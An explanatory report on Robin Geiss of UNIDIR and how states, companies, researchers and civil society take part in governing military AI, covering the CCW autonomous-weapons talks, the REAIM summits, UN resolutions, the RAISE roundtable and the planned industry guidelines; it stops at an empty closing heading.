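# Robin Geiss on the role of industry, researchers and civil society in governing AI for security

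## Who is Robin Geiss, and what can UNIDIR do about AI?

Robin Geiss (also spelled Geiß) is a German international lawyer who has directed the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) since April 2021. UNIDIR is a research body in Geneva that advises states on weapons and security but cannot make rules. Geiss argues that states cannot govern AI in matters of peace and security alone, and that companies, researchers and civil society (campaign groups, charities and other non-governmental organisations) need to take part. The UN's word for involving such groups alongside governments is "multistakeholder". The term is broad enough to cover both a company that sends the UN a written comment and one that sits in the room while diplomats draft a text, though their influence differs greatly.

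Geiss came to AI through the law of war. He holds a doctorate in law from Kiel and a master's degree from New York University, and he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, in 2004–05 and again from 2007 to 2010. He then held academic posts in Potsdam and Berlin. In February 2021, the United Nations announced that Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed him to succeed Renata Dwan of Ireland. He had most recently directed the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, which studies humanitarian and human rights law. His official biography, UNIDIR's *Robin Geiss*, also credits him with editing a research handbook on warfare and AI and with advising governments in cases before the International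 Court of Justice. Neither this biography nor the one in the UN announcement lists a job in industry.

Geiss has been interested in working with people outside government since he joined UNIDIR. A few months into the job, he told Genève internationale's *The Interview* that Guterres's call to include civil society, the private sector and young people "really encapsulates my own thinking".

### What UNIDIR can and cannot do

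The UN General Assembly created UNIDIR in 1980 and later gave it a statute as an autonomous institute within the UN. The Secretary-General appoints its director and the experts on the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which also serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees. As UNIDIR's director, Geiss is automatically a member of the board. The regular UN budget pays for only a small part of the institute's work. Voluntary contributions cover the rest, mostly from governments but also from companies, including Microsoft. Raising that money is part of the director's job.

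UNIDIR works through research, training and meetings. UNIDIR (2024) lists programmes on weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, space, and security and technology, along with courses for people new to disarmament, quarterly briefings for the UN's regional groups and an online portal on AI policy. Its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security brings together the institute's work with industry, including a discussion group called RAISE and a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. UNIDIR counted nearly 500 participants from universities, companies and civil society at its two-day conference on AI, security and ethics in 2025.

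Any influence UNIDIR has comes through people who read its papers or attend its meetings and then act elsewhere. It cannot negotiate a treaty, regulate a company or inspect a laboratory. Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors into nuclear plants, UNIDIR has no inspectors, and no state or company has to answer its questions.

That makes UNIDIR's influence hard to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, which UNIDIR submitted to the UN in 2025, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues credit their own institute with an important role in shaping the international debate. A more specific claim is that UNIDIR advised the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain in turn as hosts of the REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI. UNIDIR says this work began well before the first summit in 2023.

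### Military AI and the law of war

Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose. A program that searches hours of drone footage and flags one building as a likely weapons store is military AI, even though an officer still decides what to do. An autonomous weapon would select the building and attack it without another human decision. Autonomous weapons are one part of military AI, and many other applications, such as predicting when a vehicle will need repair, involve no force.

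Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, the officer in the same example must first have good grounds to believe that the building is a military target and not, say, a clinic. If families live next door, the officer must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off the attack if the harm would be excessive. According to Persi Paoli and colleagues, AI software could give commanders a more detailed assessment of likely civilian harm before a strike, but if nobody can reconstruct why a program flagged the building, investigators may struggle to establish afterwards whether the attack was lawful.

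The word "military" covers different activities in different states. Some use their armed forces mainly for combat, while others also send them to guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver disaster relief. According to the UNIDIR paper, rules on military AI should accommodate this variety. That is sensible diplomacy, but it also means that two governments can endorse the same sentence about "military AI" and have different activities in mind.

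Much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Programs that recognise objects in images, search documents or write code are useful to almost everyone, so civilian demand for them is far larger than any one army's. The companies that build them also employ most of the specialists and own much of the computing power. It is often cheaper for a defence ministry to buy and adapt a commercial program than to build its own. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used to identify targets in Iran in 2026, comes from Palantir, a software company that also has civilian customers.

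In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello warns that states that buy AI software from abroad can become dependent on its suppliers. She recommends that governments settle certain matters before they sign a contract, including whether they can audit the system, how the parties will report failures to each other, and how to retire the system securely.

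### Who decides, and who may speak

States discuss military AI in several places at once, under different rules.

| Process | Who decides | What companies, researchers and civil society may do |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | The convention's member states, by consensus | Civil society groups speak in meetings, but have no vote |
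| REAIM summits (2023, 2024, 2026) | Each government chooses whether to endorse the closing document | Attend and join discussions |
| General Assembly resolutions 79/239 (2024) and 80/58 (2025) | UN member states, by majority vote | No vote |
| Secretary-General's report (2025) | The UN Secretariat compiles it; it decides nothing | Send written views |
| Geneva informal exchanges (June 2026) | Nobody; the meeting had no power to decide | Participate fully |

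The CCW is a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the treaty, and any one of them can block an agreement. Campaigners can also speak at its meetings. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, commented on individual paragraphs of the draft text when the convention's expert group met in August and September 2026. That session ended with a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

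The next step went badly for the treaty's supporters. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed that a conference in November 2026 should launch negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night of closed-door drafting. At around two in the morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, without settling whether it will be binding.

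Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, blames the United States as well as Russia. The news agencies are firmer about Russia's role. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributed the weakened outcome to Russian opposition, while ABC News attributed the charge against the United States to activists. For anyone who wants a wider range of voices in these talks, the closed negotiations matter as much as the veto, because a campaign group can comment on a draft in September and have no say in the final wording in November.

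REAIM began outside the UN. The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in 2023, South Korea and four other countries co-hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and Spain held the third in A Coruña in 2026. Company staff and academics attend alongside ministers and officers. Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the summits with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons, but note that the process is not universal. No state can veto a REAIM document, but any state can decline to sign one. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that only 35 of 80 states signed the recommendations in A Coruña.

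The General Assembly took up the wider subject in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. In it, states affirmed that international law applies at every stage in the life of a military AI system, from design to decommissioning. They underlined "the importance of a multi-stakeholder approach" and encouraged governments to hold discussions with academia, civil society and the private sector. The resolution does not cover civilian AI. The line between civilian and military AI is hard to draw when an army adapts a commercial product, since the company may have made most of the design choices before the army adopted it.

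The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect and summarise the views of states. It also asked him to invite the views of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to reproduce those in an annex. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), summarises only what governments sent in, so the summary contains no views from companies. The other submissions, including those from the ICRC and civil society contributors such as the research project AutoNorms, are at the back.

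Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly passed in December 2025, further widened participation. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, with the stated purpose of letting states share their perspectives on the report, but UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, quotes the resolution as opening the meeting to the "full participation" of academia and civil society, including scientists and industry. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and 5 against. The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, opposed this one, as did Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported the American explanation that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

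The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Non-state participants also spoke. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delivered in the session on possible rules, told governments that human rights law already binds them throughout the life of an AI system, in peace and in war. Stop Killer Robots spoke in the next session. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, mentions government officials, academics and civil society but no company, though the account is short and could easily have left one out.

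Klare found no consensus at the meeting on what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, and Russia rejected anything binding. Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, thought the meeting could lead to a single permanent forum to replace the present patchwork, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

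In autumn 2026 the General Assembly moved slightly in that direction. On 30 October its First Committee, where all member states deal with disarmament, adopted a third resolution on military AI, led by South Korea and the Netherlands. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reported 171 states in favour and a provision for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. First Committee texts go to a second vote in the full Assembly, usually in December. A separate resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such large majorities are possible partly because these resolutions are not binding. The CCW can produce binding law, but a single objection can block it.

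## Why does Geiss want companies, researchers and civil society involved?

Slow progress among states is one reason Geiss wants other groups involved. He has made his case in interviews, a lecture and short statements for UNIDIR's website, usually a few sentences at a time, so readers have to piece it together. He has been clearer about what states should do than what companies should do, and he has said very little about what civil society would contribute.

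### What Geiss has said since 2021

In an interview with Genève internationale around September 2021, Geiss called himself a kind of "chief innovator" who had to make the most of UNIDIR's position between the UN system, the private sector and policymakers. He said the institute was exploring partnerships with companies, particularly on space and new technology. He was mostly describing how he wanted to run the institute, and mentioned AI only in passing.

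By March 2025, Geiss was talking about policy. In a statement published before UNIDIR's first conference on AI, security and ethics, he called the event a platform for "policymakers, experts, and industry leaders to shape responsible AI policies" (UNIDIR, 2025). He did not mention civil society, although the same announcement listed its representatives among the participants. At the conference, he moderated the opening panel of three UN officials.

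That October he spoke at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual meeting on international problems. His fellow panellists included AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern and Microsoft director Nicholas Butts. According to UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025), Geiss said that the world was in a "real-time experiment" on how AI affects societies. He warned that failing to adapt to AI in weapons and military decisions could undermine strategic stability, which in arms control usually means that nuclear powers see no advantage in striking first. In the published quotation, he does not propose who should oversee the experiment.

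At the REAIM summit in February 2026, Geiss said that with proper governance, military AI could reduce harm to civilians, for instance by "highlighting uncertainty" for the people who decide on an attack. According to UNIDIR's summary of his speech, he also asked for coherence between the summits and the growing number of UN processes.

His fullest statement came on 17 June 2026 in *A new home for AI governance*, a UNIDIR interview for the launch of the institute's Centre of Excellence. Geiss said he worried less about any single use of AI than about the combined effect of AI in military systems, cyber operations, critical infrastructure and the information environment. In response, he called for more informed dialogue, better coordination, stronger capacity and "practical cooperation among governments, industry, researchers, and civil society", rather than a "single, unified framework".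 Ahead of UNIDIR's second AI conference, where he gave opening remarks the next morning, he had said that "diverse perspectives" were essential to understanding the risks.

On 30 June he lectured at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yang reported in *‘Machine warfare is coming’* (*South China Morning Post*) that Geiss considered a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current political climate. He thought countries broadly agreed on three principles: IHL applies to AI weapons, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. He also suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define.

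Yang opens the article by paraphrasing Geiss's warning that the international community, "along with industry", must turn to pragmatic dialogue. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which co-hosted the lecture, also paraphrased him in *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026), writing that he urged countries to promote "coordinated governance between industry and governments". Given both accounts, he very probably did mention industry in Beijing, but neither records what he asked of it.

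### The steps of the argument

Geiss argues that companies, researchers and civil society have to take part in governance alongside states. His reasons are that companies make choices that shape how military AI behaves, governance is falling behind the technology, existing efforts are not connected, and a treaty is not near.

The claim about companies' choices comes from UNIDIR's texts and staff, and the rest comes from Geiss. After the February summit, UNIDIR wrote that companies' decisions on design, data, testing and support directly affect reliability and the risk of harm. Khotcholava (2026) writes in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* that the important design choices are made "long before deployment". In the June interview, Giacomo Persi Paoli, the head of UNIDIR's security and technology programme, spoke of the "critical role" of developers.

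An invented example shows how much can depend on one such choice. A program examines aerial images of 1,000 vehicles, 50 of which are military. It scores each vehicle on its resemblance to a military one and flags those that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found (of 50) | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged (of 950) | Civilian share of all flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
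| Loose | 45 | 19 | 19 of 64, about 30% |
| Strict | 35 | 2 | 2 of 37, about 5% |

The loose threshold finds ten more military vehicles and adds 17 civilian ones to the list. It wrongly flags only 2% of civilian vehicles, but because they outnumber military ones by 19 to 1, almost a third of the list is civilian. Checking each target before an attack is harder with 64 vehicles than with 37, and harder still if the officer has heard only the 2% figure. If the supplier set the threshold before delivery, it made this trade-off, possibly without the army knowing.

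An army can take back some control by specifying the threshold in the contract, but it has less control over how good the available trade-offs are. Those depend on which images the supplier used to train the program and how the supplier tested it. A program trained on pictures of open desert, for example, may do worse in a town at every threshold. The claim that companies' choices matter therefore holds even for an army that buys carefully.

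In a statement that UNIDIR (2026) released before its conference, Geiss said in June that technological change was "outstripping many existing governance frameworks". That claim needs some narrowing. He gave no measure of the gap, and the law of war already covers AI, though it lacks detail. For example, it doesn't specify how many wrongly flagged vehicles are acceptable in a program that helps an officer choose targets.

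Geiss said in the June interview that the communities discussing AI in arms control, human rights, development and digital governance do not connect effectively, and that this was the problem rather than a lack of work. Persi Paoli added that many of the most advanced practices in testing and risk management are emerging outside the security field. A defence ministry that wants to test the vehicle program might learn a good deal from people who test medical software. Inviting more groups will not by itself connect these efforts, and could produce another parallel conversation. When the interviewer said there were already many AI forums, Persi Paoli agreed but said relatively few of them dealt with peace and security.

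Geiss's pessimism about a treaty has held up so far. Even the narrower instrument on autonomous weapons that states agreed to draw up in November 2026 may not be binding.

Even if all of this is right, it does not quite follow that companies, researchers and civil society should be involved. If a treaty is far off, governments could respond with national laws, stricter purchasing rules, export controls or a deal between two great powers, none of which requires companies to take part. The lag in governance is a reason to act quickly, whoever does the work. Companies' influence over design is the only argument specific to them, and it does not apply to civil society.

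Two of Geiss's other remarks would strengthen the case. He worries about cyber operations and critical infrastructure, where private firms often run the networks under attack, so governments need their cooperation in a way they may not for tanks. At a panel in Beijing on 3 July, according to the ICRC's (2026) summary, he noted that armed groups as well as states now use drones and other unmanned systems. An agreement between states does not bind a supplier's non-state customers. Geiss does not draw either conclusion in these remarks.

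### Information, duties and rules

The strength of the argument depends on what "involved" means. A company can give governments information about how its products work. It can accept duties, such as running certain tests or refusing certain customers. Or it can help write the rules that will apply to it and its competitors.

The strongest reason to involve these groups, and the one Geiss's own words best support, is that they can provide information. He wants diverse perspectives in order to "better understand emerging risks", and he wants dialogue to be better informed. His institute visited two AI companies during his trip to Beijing, and UNIDIR (2026) said that dialogue with industry gives it "valuable insights" into new developments. Governments need the help. David Sully, the chief executive of Advai, a London company that evaluates AI for defence, told the 2025 conference that the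 usual principles for responsible AI do not explain how to carry them out. Maigné reported in *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* that Sully called the question of what makes a system robust "currently unanswered". However, a company that volunteers information can choose what to leave out, so an army that wants the test results for its vehicle program may have to make them a condition of purchase.

Geiss has said less about duties for companies. According to CISS, he wanted countries to build international law and human control into the entire life cycle of AI systems. Developers would have a lot of work to do under this proposal, but he addressed it to countries.

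His earlier legal work also puts the duties on states. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), a paper for a CCW expert meeting, Geiss asked who should answer for an autonomous weapon that breaks the law of war. He reasoned that if a soldier decides to send a robot into combat, everything it does legally counts as an act of the soldier's state. But a state breaks some rules only if someone was at fault. Even if an army tests a weapon thoroughly and a commander uses it carefully, it may still attack the wrong people. Because the commander was not negligent and a robot has no intentions, it may then be impossible to establish that the state is responsible.

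Geiss proposed two remedies, which he thought should ideally complement each other. First, states could accept strict liability, which means answering for harm without proof of fault, or a rule that presumes them liable until they show otherwise. Space law already contains strict liability for some damage, though he acknowledged that applying the idea in war, to systems designed to cause damage, needed more thought. Second, states could take on detailed duties before they deploy a weapon, such as fitting automatic shut-off devices, monitoring it live and programming it to "double-check". These duties would be light where no people were present and very heavy in a city. The only company in the argument is Volvo. Geiss cited its promise to be fully liable for accidents caused by its self-driving technology as a civilian precedent.

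The 2016 paper nevertheless contains a better reason for involving engineers than the speed of technology. Geiss wrote that a duty to take reasonable care means little when a technology is too new to have clear standards, benchmarks and practical experience behind it. Developers and researchers can supply much of what is missing. In the vehicle example, they could tell a government what error rate a careful supplier can achieve, and the government could then hold its own army to that figure. Geiss did not make this connection in 2016, but it fits both his legal argument and his later wish for cooperation.

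He has also helped put pressure on companies from outside. In 2019 he briefed a Norwegian government committee reviewing the ethical guidelines of the state pension fund, which then held about $1 trillion. According to the University of Glasgow's *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the fund afterwards prohibited investment in certain deadly autonomous weapons. Its ethics council planned to talk to companies that might be developing them, and the fund would exclude those that did not comply. The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, but it quotes a council member who said Geiss's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition of the prohibited weapons.

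The best evidence in Geiss's own words that he wants companies to help write the rules is his March 2025 remark about industry leaders helping to "shape" policies, which could mean drafting them or merely commenting on them. His colleague Gosia Loy was more definite, telling the conference that month that it was "absolutely indispensable to have this [technology] community engaged from the outset" in designing and developing the frameworks for AI safety and security. Maigné, writing for UN News, described her as co-deputy head of UNIDIR, but the conference programme, UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025), spells her name Loj and lists her as co-deputy head only of the institute's security and technology programme. Her view matches UNIDIR's practice, since UNIDIR (2026) says it wants to formulate its voluntary guidelines for companies together with industry, civil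 society and states.

Guterres was more guarded in his message to the same conference, writing that life-and-death situations must never be left to "chance, code, or corporate interest" (UNIDIR, 2025). The two positions are compatible if companies advise on a draft and states decide, but advisers can strongly influence a decision when only they understand the numbers. A supplier that helps write a testing standard for the vehicle program knows which error rate its own product can meet and has a reason to recommend it. Arnaud Valli of the defence company Comand AI acknowledged the profit motive at the conference: "We are a private company – we look for profitability as well."

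### What Geiss leaves to states and to civil society

The moratorium, the most specific proposal in these remarks, gives states the main role. "If I could make a wish", Geiss said at Tsinghua, the United States and China would address the issue between them. Scientists would define the thresholds, and so largely determine what the moratorium forbids. Companies have no stated role, though scientists would probably need company data to tell how close a system was to a threshold. Yang does not report which thresholds Geiss had in mind or how anyone would check compliance. Sully, who used to work for the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, pointed out in 2025 that AI-guided weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, leave no forensic traces.

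Geiss (2015), in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, urged Germany to seek a binding international ban on completely autonomous lethal weapons, through the UN and, if necessary, outside it. He argued that a human being must always have the final decision over life and death. In Beijing eleven years later, he still listed the principle of human control. His comment there was about whether a much broader convention was achievable, so it does not show that he has stopped wanting a ban.

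UNIDIR's conference in June 2026 also gave states a prominent place. According to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), all three speakers in the discussion of "stakeholders' roles" in governing AI were ambassadors, from France, South Korea and China.

Geiss says the least about civil society. In 2021 he endorsed including it, and in June 2026 he listed it among the four groups. He also mentioned civil society organisations as one of Geneva's attractions, but he did not give them a particular task. UNIDIR said his Beijing trip covered state authorities, research institutions and private companies, and did not mention civil society. That may reflect who was available more than whom he wanted to see.

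The vehicle example suggests a good argument for including civil society. The army wants to find military vehicles and the supplier wants to sell its program, but neither represents the people in the 19 civilian vehicles. Humanitarian organisations and campaign groups can record what happens to such people after a strike and press governments to say how many false alarms they will accept. Geiss, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, is well placed to make that argument.

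## How has UNIDIR worked with industry, and what has come of it?

UNIDIR works with companies mainly through RAISE (a discussion group it set up with Microsoft), an annual conference, and a project to write voluntary guidelines for industry. These have produced regular meetings and papers, but there is much less evidence that any company, army or government has acted differently as a result.

### RAISE and its members

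UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in March 2024 in Bellagio, Italy. Participants reviewed how armed forces and security services were using AI and picked six themes for further work. They focused on military AI because governments were already preparing for the REAIM summit in Seoul that September. UNIDIR intends the group to take up wider security questions over time.

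Before the summit, Afina and Persi Paoli, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, made recommendations on each theme.

| Theme | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | UNIDIR should keep an up-to-date lexicon of how states use terms such as "autonomy" and "control", list the risks, and map where states agree |
| Trust building | States should find incentives for companies and armies to comply, set evidence-based red lines, and have legal requirements translated into technical ones |
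| Human element | Researchers should study where people improve or worsen a system's performance; budgets should cover training and oversight |
| Data practices | Standards for data should be verifiable; legal reviews and human rights assessments should be repeated |
| Life cycle management | Buyers and suppliers need procurement guidelines and a process for retiring old systems |
| Destabilisation | States and companies need norms of behaviour, binding or not, and safeguards against AI reaching malicious users |

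A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would break the law. The recommendation to repeat these legal reviews matters because AI software can change after the first one. Suppose the supplier of the vehicle program from the previous section sends out an update that moves the threshold from strict to loose. The civilian share of flagged vehicles would rise from about 5% to about 30%, and the earlier review would no longer describe the product in use.

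Afina and Persi Paoli point out that carrying a weapon means different things in different cultures. A program trained on images from a place where only fighters carry rifles could mistake an armed herder elsewhere for a combatant.

Afina and Persi Paoli ask more of governments and UNIDIR than of companies. They say firms should adopt policies that cover the whole life of their products and, if they have the money, help pay for research and meetings. They also want someone to monitor and enforce compliance, and suggest that states could agree on technical benchmarks internationally and apply them at home.

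The list of members in UNIDIR's *RAISE*, the group's web page, had 26 names in July 2026.

| Main affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities, research institutes and policy groups (including one independent researcher) | 13 |
| Companies | 6 |
| Governments (Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore) | 3 |
| UN bodies (UNIDIR and the UN human rights office) | 3 |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | 1 |

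Two of the six company members work for Microsoft. The others work for Advai and Cassi AI, two small British firms, and for Hitachi America and Fujitsu. Excluding the four people at the UN and the ICRC, six members work in Europe (counting Russia), six in Asia, five for American institutions and three in Africa, with one each in Ecuador and Israel. These counts are approximate because several people hold two posts.

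RAISE has an unusually wide membership for a group that discusses military technology. It includes researchers from Beijing and Moscow and a British company that tests AI for defence ministries. UNIDIR calls it the "sole multistakeholder platform" with experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. The public list includes institutions in China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none in France, so the claim must depend on the nationality of someone listed or on members who are not listed.

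UNIDIR says that some members have chosen not to appear publicly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Palantir are missing from the public list, as is every Chinese AI company, but any of them could be taking part privately. The list also includes no campaign group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC and a few non-profit policy institutes come closest to representing civilians.

RAISE has also held sessions at events run by others. UNIDIR and Microsoft ran one at the Seoul summit on the six themes, and in June 2025 the group held a workshop at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), Michael Karimian of Microsoft told the workshop that companies are well placed to spot risks early in development. He wanted security products to come with clear information on their limits, and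 with documentation, monitoring and auditing.

Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another member, doubted that companies would open up their algorithms, because they protect their core technology as intellectual property. If she is right, governments may receive the documentation Karimian described but be unable to check it. She also said that platforms like RAISE are difficult to fund.

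George Aden Maggett, a judge on Egypt's Supreme Court, asked from the audience about responsibility when the technology companies are in rich countries and the people affected are in poorer ones. The panellists agreed that governments, companies, civil society and individuals all share responsibility, in different roles, but that answer gives an injured civilian little idea whom to hold to account.

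### The conferences of 2025 and 2026

UNIDIR organized its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics, in March 2025, around the six RAISE themes. The timing was useful because governments and others still had a few weeks to send the Secretary-General their views for his report on military AI.

In *Benchmark I*, UNIDIR's report on the governance discussions, Afina and Mannsperger write that companies agree more on the terms they use than on what those terms mean. Companies' principles for responsible AI tend to include fairness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and accountability. When defence ministries adopted the term "responsible AI", they put less weight on privacy and on being able to explain a system's output, and more on reliability and control.

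Karimian said that even "reliability" needs a common definition and a measurable threshold. With the loose threshold, for example, the vehicle program misses 5 military vehicles and wrongly flags 19 civilian ones, so it classifies 976 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as 97.6% accurate, but an officer who looks only at the flagged vehicles would find that about three in ten are civilian. A contract that requires only "high reliability" does not settle which of these measures applies.

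Translation adds to the problem. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, a RAISE member, told the conference that a single Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security", and that this had caused lasting confusion in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. She considered a shared glossary a precondition for governance. The year before, UNIDIR had set itself the task of producing a lexicon.

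Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a French defence company, thought regulation would almost always trail technology and that rules in one country would not stop development elsewhere. He wanted to know which values and legal standards were non-negotiable. Jibu Elias of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, criticised the industry's habit of moving fast. In this view, a slower pace gives developers time to anticipate harm.

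The second conference took place on 18 and 19 June 2026, immediately after the UN's informal exchanges on military AI. UNIDIR says the conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not define "reached". Most of those people must have been online, so the figure is little help in judging whether more people took part than in 2025, when nearly 500 did.

Companies had a prominent place in the UNIDIR programme. At least ten sent speakers, including Cisco, IBM and Hitachi America. A 50-minute panel called "The responsibility chain: From international norms to industry practice" brought together these five people:

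- Anke Allenhoefer of Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones
- Emelie Roer-Eide of Kongsberg Gruppen, a Norwegian arms manufacturer
- Michael Karimian of Microsoft
- Alex Tsado of Udu Technologies
- Wafa Ben Hassine of the UN human rights office (OHCHR)

The choice of speakers was sensible because military AI often passes through several companies before it reaches an army. One may supply the computing power, another the software that recognises targets, and a third the missile or vehicle that carries it. If the finished system fails, each company can blame the others, and a rule that applies only to the final manufacturer may not cover the design choice that caused the failure.

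Michael Adams of Palantir gave a half-hour demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance". Diplomats had a chance to question the company behind Maven, a system US forces had already used in a war. Ben Fawcett of Advai presented a tool for evaluating and buying defence AI. These sessions gave the companies an audience of potential customers as well as regulators.

The investors' panel had speakers from Simplex Heritage, the consultancy AWO and the Heartland Initiative, which advises investors on human rights in conflict areas. Without waiting for a treaty, investors can put pressure on a company by asking how it screens customers or by selling its shares.

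UNIDIR has posted a video of the 2026 conference. The programme gives names and titles but does not record what Helsing, Kongsberg or Palantir said they would do. The written report on governance at the 2025 conference took more than a year to appear.

### The industry guidelines

UNIDIR's most ambitious project with companies is the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain, on which it partners with OHCHR. The framework is meant to set out responsible conduct for companies and help governments buy AI responsibly. According to the project's web page, it will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines.

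UNIDIR says it will ground the text in international law and draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2011. The principles are not a treaty, but they say companies should respect human rights wherever they operate. A company should look for ways its products might contribute to abuses, try to prevent them, and help put things right for people it has harmed. The principles are a useful starting point because the law of war mainly addresses states and armed groups.

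For the vehicle program, that could mean asking before the sale which army wants it and where it will be used. The supplier would test it on images from that region, disclose the error rates, and keep checking after delivery. Afina and Mannsperger summarise related suggestions that OHCHR staff made at the 2025 conference. These included limiting the data a company collects, testing for ways its handling of data could cause harm, and keeping records that allow investigators to reconstruct what went wrong.

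The design choices that UNIDIR lists as important, from data and testing to maintenance, suggest what the guidelines will cover, but UNIDIR has not said how specific they will be. A guideline to "test appropriately" would change little. An army could write a more specific guideline into a contract, such as a requirement that companies report the share of flagged targets that turn out to be civilian.

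The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, while others have chosen to remain unlisted. All three named contributors have people in RAISE, as does OHCHR, so the project seems to have grown out of that group. UNIDIR states that contributing implies no endorsement and no binding commitment. That makes it easier for a cautious company to join, but a company's being listed is therefore no evidence that it will follow the guidelines.

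At the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed-door roundtable for companies under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. UNIDIR reported that participants discussed how systems might be misused, gaps in testing, priorities for governance and whether the framework was worth having at this point, but it did not report what they concluded.

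UNIDIR launched a project to develop the framework in A Coruña, rather than a finished framework, but its descriptions of the framework's status are confusing. In an article on 12 February, it wrote that it had "launched" the framework at the summit and that this "sets out" voluntary guidelines, yet it also asked for collaborators to help develop it. The project page was clearer, describing a "programme of work" to develop guidelines that did not yet exist. In their report for the June conference, Afina and Mannsperger likewise listed the launch of a "project for the development of" the framework.

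UNIDIR does not appear to have released the guidelines since, though a draft may well be circulating among the contributors. In an article for UNIDIR on 28 October 2026, Khotcholava called a shared framework "vital for States", but that does not show that the framework is finished.

UNIDIR has made faster progress on its advice to governments than on its guidelines for companies. *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2026), published on 19 October, covers the technical, legal and political questions states should consider when planning how to use AI in defence. UNIDIR was still calling it a draft shortly before the June conference. The company guidelines are probably harder to finish, since UNIDIR wants governments, civil society and competing firms to help write them.

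### The Centre of Excellence and the visits in Beijing

Since June 2026 all three projects have belonged to the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR (2026) calls its "global, permanent platform" for this work. A permanent platform would help a project that needs companies to keep talking for years, but UNIDIR still depends on voluntary contributions, so the funding problem that Jingjie He raised remains. In November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event on the centre's progress and activities in its first six months.

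During his Beijing trip that summer, Geiss promoted the centre to Chinese officials as a way to help states build expertise. UNIDIR also visited two AI companies there but identifies only RealAI, which works on AI security, in a photo credit. It describes the visits as a way to keep its research "grounded in current technological realities" and mentions no agreement with either company.

The trip did produce an agreement with Tsinghua University, which formalises a research partnership but commits no company or government to anything. UNIDIR says the agreement built on Xiao Qian's membership of RAISE, making it one of the few results UNIDIR traces to the group.

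### Outputs and effects

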